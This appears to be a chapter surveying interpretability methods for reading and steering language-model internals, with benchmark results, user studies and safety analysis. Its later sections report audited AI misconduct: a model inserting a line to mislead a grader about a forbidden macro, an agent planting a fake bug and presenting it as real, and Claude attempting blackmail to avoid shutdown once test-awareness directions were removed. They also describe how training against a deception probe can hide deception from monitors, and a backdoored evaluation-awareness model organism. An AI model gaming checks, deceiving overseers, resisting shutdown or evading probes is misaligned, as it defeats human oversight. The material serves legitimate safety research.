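The woman in the first section asked a chatbot what leaving present to buy her teacher, without giving her own age. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model represents her as a teenager (a read query) and what it would output if it did not (a set query). The researcher can attempt at least one of these queries with any of the methods, but the work ranges from typing a sentence to running a training job.

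### One question, eight ways

Prompting takes a few seconds. The researcher asks "How old do you think I am?", then goes back to the original request and adds "Answer as if I were forty". But the model may have guessed an age only because the researcher asked.

A probe requires an open model and a large set of conversations with users of known age. Chen and colleagues also used a probe to change the model's activations, adding the probe's direction at ten layers, at a strength they had chosen on a few separate questions. Teenagers were hard to label. When GPT-4 checked the training conversations, it most often disagreed about whether a user was a child or an adolescent.

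Weight editing cannot answer the first half. ROME doesn't suit the second half either, because it changes facts about a named subject and the model has no stored fact about "this user". Training on synthetic documents might teach the model that all its users are adults, but it takes a lot of work, and other methods can test the question in minutes.

For steering, the researcher has a language model write system prompts that describe the user as a teenager or as an adult, then computes a vector from the target model's replies, as for a persona vector. The researcher can use this vector to read whether the model takes the user for a teenager. Subtracting it while the model replies should produce the advice the model would give an adult, once the researcher has found a suitable strength.

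With a ready-made J-lens, the researcher looks for "teen" or "school" among the ranked words at the end of the woman's message. If "teen" ranks highly, the researcher can swap it for "adult" to answer the second half of the question; otherwise, the swap will probably fail.

A researcher can ask an activation oracle a question such as "Does the model think the user is a teenager?" almost unchanged. The researcher should then ask the same question without supplying any activations, to see whether the answer stays the same. The researcher can also use LatentQA to calculate a change to the activations that makes "The user is an adult" a more likely answer.

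A natural language autoencoder does not accept questions, so the researcher reads several descriptions and hopes that one mentions age. If a description mentions a teenager, the researcher can change that word to "adult", convert both versions back into activations, and steer with the difference.

In Steerling-8B, the researcher searches the concept panel for a concept such as adolescence, suppresses it and regenerates the reply. This is almost as easy as prompting, but it shows how Steerling-8B represents the woman, which may differ from how her own chatbot represents her. The question doesn't apply to a reinforcement-learning agent such as Dreamer, because it has no conversation partner to represent.

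The requirements look like this for questions in general:

| Method | Access | Labelled data | One-off preparation | Cost per query | Questions accepted | Read, set or roll forward | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Chat window | None | None | One reply | Anything a person can phrase | All three, in words | Clear writing |
| Probes | Activations | Examples of each possible answer | Train a small classifier | Almost none for a reading | One property with fixed answers | Read; sometimes set | Programming, basic statistics |
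| Weight editing | Weights | A new fact, or thousands of generated documents | One calculation or training run per claim | One reply | "What if this were true?" | Set | Programming; model training for documents |
| Steering | Activations | Contrasting examples, or none with an SAE | Find a direction, tune its strength | One reply per strength | Traits, topics and moods | Set; often read | Programming, careful testing |
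| J-lens | Activations; derivatives for preparation | None | Average over 1,000 passages | A small calculation, or one reply per swap | Concepts that fit in one token | Read and set | Programming, some linear algebra |
| Activation oracle | Activations | About a million training examples, mostly automatic | 10–90 hours of training | One short answer | Any question in English | Mainly read | Little to ask, more to check |
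| NLA | Activations | Generated summaries to start training | Hundreds of GPU-hours for a large model | About 500 tokens per activation | None; it chooses what to mention | Read; set by editing text | Little to read, more to check |
| Built-in interface | A model trained for it | Concept labels, or recorded actions and rewards | The model's whole training run | Little extra | Listed concepts, or effects of actions | Read and set, or roll forward | Little to use, a great deal to build |

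An oracle is much harder to train than a probe, but a person who downloads one that is already trained can ask it new questions immediately. A probe needs another set of examples and another classifier for each new question.

Those examples have become cheap to generate, at least for concepts that a language model can write about. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) generated its examples for less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 it used per concept cost under a cent. Checking that the examples differ only in the intended way takes more effort.

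### AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested whether methods that work on activations can compete with prompting and fine-tuning. They used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and for each layer they took 500 concepts from a published list of sparse-autoencoder features. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that contained each concept, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary replies for comparison.

The benchmark has two parts. In the detection test, a method must detect whether a passage contains the concept. Some passages are traps that use a related word in another sense, such as a text about a savings bank when the concept is river banks. In the control test, a method must bring the concept into the model's replies to everyday requests. A judge model gives each reply the overall score from 0 to 2 described in the section on steering. Each concept has ten requests, five for choosing the steering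 strength and five for the final score.

These are averages over the four layers. For detection, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with small add-on matrices (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
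| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Simple methods detected concepts very well. The difference vector, the probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically tied for first place. But the probe was almost useless for control, much as a probe in the taxi experiment read the taxi's position well but was poor at changing it. Similarly, choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised the detection score a lot but didn't improve control.

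The detection results are weaker evidence about world-models than they seem. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so most of the information was in the words themselves. "Prompting" in this test meant having a separate judge model read the passage, so it didn't involve the target model's own understanding. A high score here doesn't show that a method could detect what a model has inferred about the age of a user who never mentions it.

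### Why prompting led on control

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) points out that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. AxBench's results fit this explanation. At layer 20, prompting's score rose from 0.731 on the smaller model to 1.075 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's rose only from 0.509 to 0.630. A larger model presumably follows instructions better, which helps a prompt more than it helps an added vector.

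In the benchmark, another language model wrote a tailored prompt for each concept. In the SteerScope comparison, Yang and colleagues tested this kind of prompt against a fixed template with the concept's name filled in. On Gemma-2-2B, the tailored prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 points and lowered relevance by 0.11, while the template raised the concept score by 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30. Someone who types the first instruction that comes to mind may therefore get less from prompting than the benchmark suggests.

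Automatic labels also handicapped sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues say these labels often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the poor result.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested that explanation by labelling features differently. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, through Gemma-2-9B and recorded how often each feature was active in each post. They then matched features to the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sites, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting.

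This shows that labels matter, but not that an SAE can match LoRA on any concept a user might choose. Jørgensen and Hansen started from the features and kept the ones that matched a common tag, whereas the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own list of concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because the tags were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a form of "controlled damage", more useful for research than in a product.

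### What later methods changed

Newer methods have closed the gap on AxBench's own measure. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, which trains an intervention on preferences between replies in both directions, towards the concept and away from it. Heyman and Vandeputte list its layer-20 scores alongside those of HyperSteer and their own PSR, two methods from the section on steering:

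| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

PSR beats prompting because its replies express the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they are noticeably less relevant to the request. When Yang and colleagues counted a wider range of side effects, PSR no longer had an advantage over prompting.

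None of this makes steering easier to use than prompting. PSR learns from examples of successful prompting, so someone first has to write prompts that work. It also needs a fairly large share of the 144 examples per concept to reach its full effect, as do LoRA and ReFT-r1. According to Yang and colleagues, HyperSteer and plain difference vectors keep much more of their effect with only a few examples, but the difference vector's full effect is small.

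Prompts also needed less readjustment. When Yang and colleagues switched the requests to Gemma-2-2B from English to four other languages, the tailored prompts kept all of their overall improvement. PSR kept 92%, HyperSteer 57% and the difference vector 46%.

A user with white-box access can combine the two methods. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of formatting instructions, Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of the instructions with a prompt, 66.1% with single-layer PSR, and 93.1% with both. The combination improved compliance in all four models tested, though it made some models' text less coherent.

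AxBench's control score suits the question about the teenager poorly in one respect, because it is higher for replies that visibly contain the concept. A reply that kept mentioning adulthood would score well, but the researcher wants ordinary advice about a present, written as the model would write it for an adult. Chen and colleagues' test, in which GPT-4 had to tell from the advice alone which age the researchers had set, is a closer fit for a set query.

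### Nineteen people and a dashboard

The benchmarks don't measure whether people can use what these methods show. Chen and colleagues tested this with TalkTuner, their dashboard for the chatbot's estimates of its user. Each of 19 participants asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task in an ordinary chat window, one with the estimates displayed, and one with both the estimates and controls for changing them.

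After six turns of conversation, the displayed age, gender and education matched the participants' own answers 78% of the time on average. This is well below the probes' accuracy on synthetic conversations, but the two figures measure different things, since a wrong display can mean either that the probe misread the model or that the model misjudged the person. One man found that the dashboard listed him as a woman, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses. The display had apparently reported the model's mistaken belief correctly, which is the purpose of a read query. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this.

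Averaged over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), and some women found this frustrating.

The controls were a convenient way to ask "what if" questions. Without being asked to compare them with prompting, five participants said they preferred clicking a button to repeatedly typing out their personal details. Nearly half of the participants noticed biased answers. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got an eight-day one after setting his socioeconomic status towards "low". A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the better settings didn't match her profile.

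Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.1 on a scale from 1 to 7) and to use the controls (6.0). However, five found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them, and seven worried about privacy. The study shows that people found the controls easier, but it didn't directly compare them with typed prompts, so it doesn't show that people would have missed the same biases with prompts.

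### A personality chart for chatbot designers

Karny and colleagues ran a larger and more controlled test of their persona-vector chart. They recruited 80 people in the United States online through Prolific. Each participant wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support, and guessed how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy. They then had ten minutes to talk to it and could revise the prompt. Forty-two participants saw the chart before chatting, and the others did not.

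Participants tended to expect their chatbots to be more empathetic and honest, and less sycophantic, than the persona scores indicated. Seeing a chart of these scores made little difference to what they did. People who saw it wrote 1.64 different prompts on average, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and the finished chatbots had similar scores. Those who saw the chart did not feel better able to predict unintended behaviour, but they rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and wanted to use it again.

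The reported effect on trust is weaker than it first appears. After the conversation, trust averaged 5.60 out of 7 with the chart and 5.13 without it, a difference that just reaches statistical significance. But the group with the chart had started out slightly more trusting, and the change in trust during the study did not differ significantly between the groups.

The quality of the readings may be part of the problem, and a layperson can't judge it from a chart. Karny and colleagues tested each vector on prompts written to express a trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73–90% of the variation in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination, where a warning would be especially useful. Shorter prompts also gave more extreme scores even when they meant the same thing, and the scores were stable only for complete, properly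 punctuated sentences.

The task may also have been too easy for the chart to matter, since most sensible prompts produce an acceptable supportive chatbot. The chart did help one participant catch a real problem. This participant had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, saw that the chatbot gave them little weight, and then received false information from it. Karny and colleagues suggest testing harder tasks and longer periods of use. So far, there is good evidence that people like these interfaces but very little that the interfaces help them make better decisions.

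### Tools that need no laboratory

A person with a web browser can already try several of the methods. Lin and Chanin have added a way to edit the assistant's side of the conversation on Neuronpedia, the website that hosts Anthropic's NLAs for open models. For example, a user can change "cat" to "dog" in a reply and see how the description of that token changes.

The site also offers steering, labelled SAE features for many open models, and an example notebook for using its NLAs from users' own code. The default request limit allows 1,920 tokens an hour, so a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours. That rate is enough to investigate a few suspicious sentences but not to monitor a chatbot.

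Anyone who needs a probe, a swap or a custom experiment has to write code. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes two tools for this. NNsight is a programming library for reading and changing the activations of open-weight models, and NDIF is a service that runs the experiments on remote hardware. With these tools, users don't need to own enough GPUs for a large model, but they still have to decide which layer and token to examine and what would count as an answer.

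Other researchers have done much of the one-off preparation and released the results, including activation oracles for the Qwen3 models and J-lenses for various open models. Wu and colleagues published ready-made directions for about 16,000 concepts in Gemma models, so a user may find one for "teenager" without collecting any examples. But each of these tools works only with the model it was made for, and often only at one layer. Users are therefore limited to the supported models, which may not include the one they are curious about.

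### What users of closed models can reach

These public tools need open weights, so they don't work on closed models such as Claude or Gemini. The developers of those models have the weights, and they use probes, lenses and NLAs on them internally. However, Anthropic has released NLAs only for other companies' open models, and it kept the steered Golden Gate Claude online for just a day.

In late 2026, someone outside these companies who wants to know whether a closed chatbot takes a user for a teenager can mostly study only its text. The best option is often to vary a clue about age rather than ask the chatbot directly. The researcher can send the request for a teacher's present several times, sometimes mentioning homework and sometimes grandchildren, and compare the advice. This largely shows whether the user's apparent age affects the advice, but not what the model assumed when there was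 no clue. The word "grandchildren" may also affect the advice in ways unrelated to age.

The researcher could also run the conversation through an open model and use a probe or an oracle on that model. If the open model represents the woman as a teenager, her message evidently contains enough information to suggest that she is one. The closed model may represent her the same way, but nobody outside the company can check.

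## Safety compared

Reading a model's internal state and writing to it carry different risks. Reading doesn't change the model, but someone may act on a wrong reading, for instance by releasing a model that an audit wrongly cleared. Writing changes what the model does, sometimes in areas nobody was checking, and the change can be hard to spot later. A transcript shows the prompt but not whether the reply was steered. A weight edit affects everyone who later uses that copy of the model.

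### How readings go wrong

| Way of reading | Typical error | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The reply omits what the model represents, or reports something it inferred only when asked | Take a reading from before the question |
| Probe | It responds to something that usually accompanies the property | Test it on text where the two come apart |
| J-lens | It has no word for the concept, or shows a word for an innocent reason | Look for related words, then try a swap |
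| Activation oracle | It guesses from the question | Ask again without any activations |
| NLA | It invents details | Look for themes that recur at nearby tokens |

The J-lens can list only single tokens, so some concepts appear in pieces. In one audit that Gurnee and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake", "injection", "prompt" and "fraud". A reader had to recognise "prompt" and "injection" as one idea, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads. A concept that doesn't break into recognisable single tokens might not show up at all.

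Words in the readout can also look more incriminating than they are. In another audit, the lens showed the word "hiding" while the model was calling a tool, before there was any result to hide. The researchers attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

Verbalisers tend to invent details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLA verbalisers to answer questions, simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. One verbaliser, asked about a model's answer to a question on electronic locks, gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers find such inventions harder to detect than an ordinary NLA's, because the verbaliser can build a plausible story around the question.

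A false alarm often does less harm than a missed problem, because someone can investigate the alarm, while nobody has a reason to look into a problem that wasn't flagged. But when the problem is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain deception, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 deceptive transcripts and 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. The arrangement used with the Gemini probes suits this situation, because a slower model checks the doubtful cases.

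### What a model may be unable to put into words

A model may contain information that it cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the trigger is a certain date. The activations must differ when the date appears, or the model could not react to it. But the part of the network that reacts to the date need not connect to the parts that would let the model name it as a trigger. Asking the model what triggers the behaviour would then fail, even if training had not taught it to conceal the answer.

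A verbaliser could inherit this gap, because it usually starts as a copy of the target model. Training might teach it the missing words, but an NLA's training rewards only descriptions that help rebuild the activation. A trigger that almost never occurs in the training text would have almost no effect on that reward.

Simpler linear methods, such as probes, don't depend on the model being able to describe a trigger. If the trigger moves the activation along some direction, a probe can detect the movement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these more mechanical techniques may find triggers that a model cannot describe. Similarly, in the experiments on blind spots in activation oracles, probes could find the secret word inside oracles that failed to name it.

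Linear methods also have limitations. To train a probe, an auditor needs examples with and without the trigger, which are hard to get if nobody knows what the trigger is. A sparse autoencoder does not need such examples, but it may have no feature for such a rare trigger. Both can also miss information that the model stores nonlinearly. A verbaliser may be able to use that information because it is a whole network.

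Nobody knows how much information is impossible to verbalise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say such information doesn't appear to have been a barrier in their audits, though an audit would not normally reveal what it had missed. The character count in the line-breaking experiment is only a partial parallel, because it was missing from the J-lens while the model broke its lines, but the model could state it when asked.

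### A test model with a hidden signal

To measure how often these methods miss something, researchers need a model whose hidden state they know. Such a model is especially hard to get for evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A drop in unprompted mentions therefore doesn't show that a model recognizes fewer tests.

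Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues report these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. A model organism here is a model that researchers train to have a particular property so they can study it. Theirs is a version of Qwen3.5-27B that signals its evaluation awareness with a symbol.

1. They had GPT-4.1 write 164,470 documents about a fictional company whose X100 models add the sign § to an answer whenever they recognise an evaluation. They then trained Qwen on the documents.
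2. The model learned to write §, but its reasoning also discussed at length whether it was in a test. The researchers had another model edit those passages out of a set of transcripts.
3. They trained Qwen to prefer the edited transcripts to the originals. This removed most mentions of tests from its reasoning but kept § in its answers.

When its system prompt identified it as an X100 model, the finished model wrote § on 99.7% of questions from the MMLU knowledge test, in 14.8% of real conversations from WildChat, and on 5.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench. The HarmBench rate rose to 94.3% when the system prompt also included a statement that this was an evaluation, and fell to zero when it included a statement that this was not an evaluation.

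Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict § from activations before the model wrote it. They tested ten probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readouts and an activation oracle. All came from the original Qwen model, so none contained information about what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUC for the best version of each, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Prompts | J-lens | Probe | Activation oracle |
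|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat conversations | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH reasoning problems | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench, a test of evaluation awareness | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers, a second such test | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

None of the tools detected the awareness reliably, and these figures somewhat overstate their performance because each column shows the best of many versions. The oracle's training seems to have helped only a little, since the plain Qwen model reached a median of 0.580 without it, again using the best version.

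The BBH problems show how a probe can detect something that only correlates with its target. One probe, trained on contrasting statements about testing and deployment, scored 0.931 on the BBH problems but below 0.5 on the other three sets. The BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted § with an AUC of 0.973, so the probe could have been detecting a style of instruction.

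Yet the same probe's direction was useful for steering. Pushing the model towards "evaluation" raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing it towards "deployment" lowered the rate to 0.2%. The taxi probe was good for reading but poor for steering, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

The § symbol is also an imperfect label. It appears with test-like formats that the original model often remarked on, but it doesn't track that model's suspicions about a user's intentions. In tool-use tasks, the model rarely wrote § even when its system prompt stated that it was under evaluation. Some apparent errors may therefore be correct readings of a model that failed to write §.

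In other respects the test was easy, since the cues were obvious and the model had learned to act on them. The result is compatible with the NLA measurements from the Opus 4.6 audit, which compared whole sets of transcripts. Judging whether a model recognised a single prompt as a test is harder, and the study did not include NLAs.

### What else steering changes

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods and found that side effects generally grow with the intended effect. Two other benchmarks show more clearly which behaviours change.

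Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tried five steering methods on three open models. They steered refusal, hallucination and social bias, and used 18 datasets to measure nine aspects of safety. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

E = √[ (1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)² ]

where y_d is the score on dataset d before steering, y′_d is the score afterwards, and the sum covers the n datasets outside the steered behaviour. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 0.1, another falls by 0.1 and a third stays the same, the average change is zero but E is about 0.08. An improvement counts as much as a decline, so E measures unintended change and not only harm.

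Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2% throughout. Social behaviours, including flattering users and prolonging conversations unnecessarily, were the most vulnerable, with declines of up to 76%. Steering against hallucination also shifted political answers, with effects ranging from 28% to the left to 25% to the right depending on the model. A developer who tested the method on one model would have learned little about its effect on another.

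It often helped to steer only when a prompt's activations resembled those of the prompts the method was meant for. But this worked poorly for bias, because the bias prompts resembled ordinary ones so closely that the steering switched on too often.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured the effects in more detail. They steered three open models at five strengths and had a judge model score each answer from 1 to 4 for 67 behaviours. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a line relating the score for one to how strongly they steered the other.

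Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a side effect, with a median size of 0.20–0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so these effects come from particular directions rather than from any disturbance to the activations. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers.

The effects often depended on which behaviour the researchers steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. That undermines the common precaution of comparing two directions with cosine similarity, which measures how closely they align. Cosine similarity is the same whichever direction comes first, so it cannot predict these opposite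 effects. In these tests, even its best variant explained at most 23% of the variation.

Steering can weaken a model's safeguards even when that is not its purpose.

Ong and colleagues also found a way to predict side effects without steering the model. They used ordinary text to learn how a change at the steered layer carries through to a later layer, then used probes at the later layer to estimate the change's effect on each behaviour. When the method flagged a side effect as large, its prediction of whether the behaviour would increase or decrease was correct 68–78% of the time. That is accurate enough to help choose what to test, which is useful because the full map required about 128,000 answers per model.

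### Training against a readout

A developer with a probe for deception might want to use it in training, by adding the probe's output to the loss:

L = L_task + λ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of deception that the probe calculates from activation x, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training can lower p(x) by making the model less deceptive or by moving the representation of deception to a place the probe doesn't measure, and the formula rewards both equally.

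Suppose an activation has two numbers, deception appears as (3, 0), and the probe measures only the first number. Training could change the activation to (0, 3), and later layers could adapt to use the second number instead. The probe's score would drop from 3 to 0, so the training would appear to have worked, even though the model would behave exactly as before.

The § model illustrates the same problem with a different readout, its written reasoning. After training, the reasoning rarely mentioned tests, but the model still wrote § in response to them. Someone monitoring only the reasoning could have concluded that the model no longer detected most tests. Donnelly and colleagues produced this separation on purpose, since they also trained the model to keep the symbol. Their result shows that training can remove the visible sign of recognition without removing the recognition, but it doesn't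 show how often ordinary training would do so.

The main argument for keeping some readouts out of training is that a probe that never affected the loss can still help show whether deception has decreased or only become harder to detect. Developers also have to keep these probes out of model selection. If they train ten versions and release the one in which the probe detects the least deception, they may be selecting the version that best evades the probe, though this pressure is much weaker than that of training on the probe directly.

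Holding a readout back from training gives up a possibly useful training signal, and it helps only if that readout differs enough from the ones used in training. Two probes trained on the same examples might fail on the same inputs.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to change a model's internal state without training on any readout. They took transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, added a question asking the model to reflect, and trained it to reply with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. They then tested the model without asking it to reflect.

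In one test, an agent that had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one had to report its progress. On a scale where 0 is open admission and 1 is presenting the bug as real, training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. After training, the J-lens also showed more words such as "ethical" and "honestly" before the report began. When the researchers removed 176 directions for such words, the score rose to 0.22. The lens was not used in the training, so it could serve as a separate check on what the training had changed.

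### What audits use the readings for

In audits, these methods mostly help researchers find suspicious moments and form hypotheses. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, a task prohibited macros, which are reusable pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. It gave no reason in its text, but the NLA's descriptions referred to a grader that the line might mislead.

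The J-lens showed a similar moment in the audit of Opus 4.6, when the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model's text mentioned anything deceptive.

Nobody can look up the right interpretation of such a reading, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens on models with known hidden motives. One was a model the NLA auditors had also investigated, which exploits supposed biases in reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of its readouts even for requests as neutral as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared for a comparison model without the motive, and the logit lens showed neither word. The lens could therefore be useful for screening, but the researchers don't claim it is sufficient for monitoring, partly because a plan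 might depend on a concept that can't be expressed in a single token.

### Removing "fake" and "fictional"

Gurnee and colleagues used a set query to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a version of the blackmail test in which an executive plans to shut the model down. While the model read the test's emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

The researchers chose 28 tokens that suggested an artificial situation, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing". They removed the corresponding directions at every token position in the middle layers, and ran six versions of the test 30 times each with and without the change.

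The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. If the change had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the altered group would be less than 1 in 8,000. Runs of the same prompt are not fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model's awareness of the test had prevented misconduct in some runs. In the altered runs, the model reasoned as if the shutdown were real, and in a minority it concluded that blackmail was the only workable option. In most altered runs it still refused, often arguing that blackmail is always wrong. The model could evidently still reason about ethics, so the intervention had not simply broken it.

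But the intervention may have impaired the model's judgment as well as removing its suspicion of a test. The 28 tokens included fragments of "false", "hypothetical" and "experiment", which a model might also need for doubting a claim or imagining the consequences of an action. Removing them could make it more credulous or less able to consider alternatives. Some of the blackmail would then come from this impairment and not from a tendency that the model had previously withheld.

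Evidence from other interventions is mixed. Random directions had tiny effects in Ong and colleagues' study, which suggests that arbitrary interference rarely changes behaviour much. But that study added single directions to smaller models, whereas this experiment removed a group of related ones. The reflection training experiment is a closer comparison. Removing ethics-related directions from the original Haiku 4.5 left its dishonesty score unchanged on the test with the planted bug, but a similar removal raised the deception score from 0.38 to 0.48 on a second test, where the model had instructions to deceive users. So removing directions can worsen conduct even when the model does not suspect a test. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports that steering itself can produce broad misconduct.

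Studies of awareness in written reasoning don't settle the question either. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on open models' answers.

The experiment is good evidence that these representations help prevent blackmail in this test. It is much weaker evidence about how often Sonnet 4.5 would attempt blackmail in real use, because people don't use the altered model. A stricter control would remove 28 equally active directions for unrelated words. Researchers could also leave the activations unchanged and rewrite the emails until the lens no longer showed "fake" or "fictional". If blackmail still appeared, the intervention could not have caused it.
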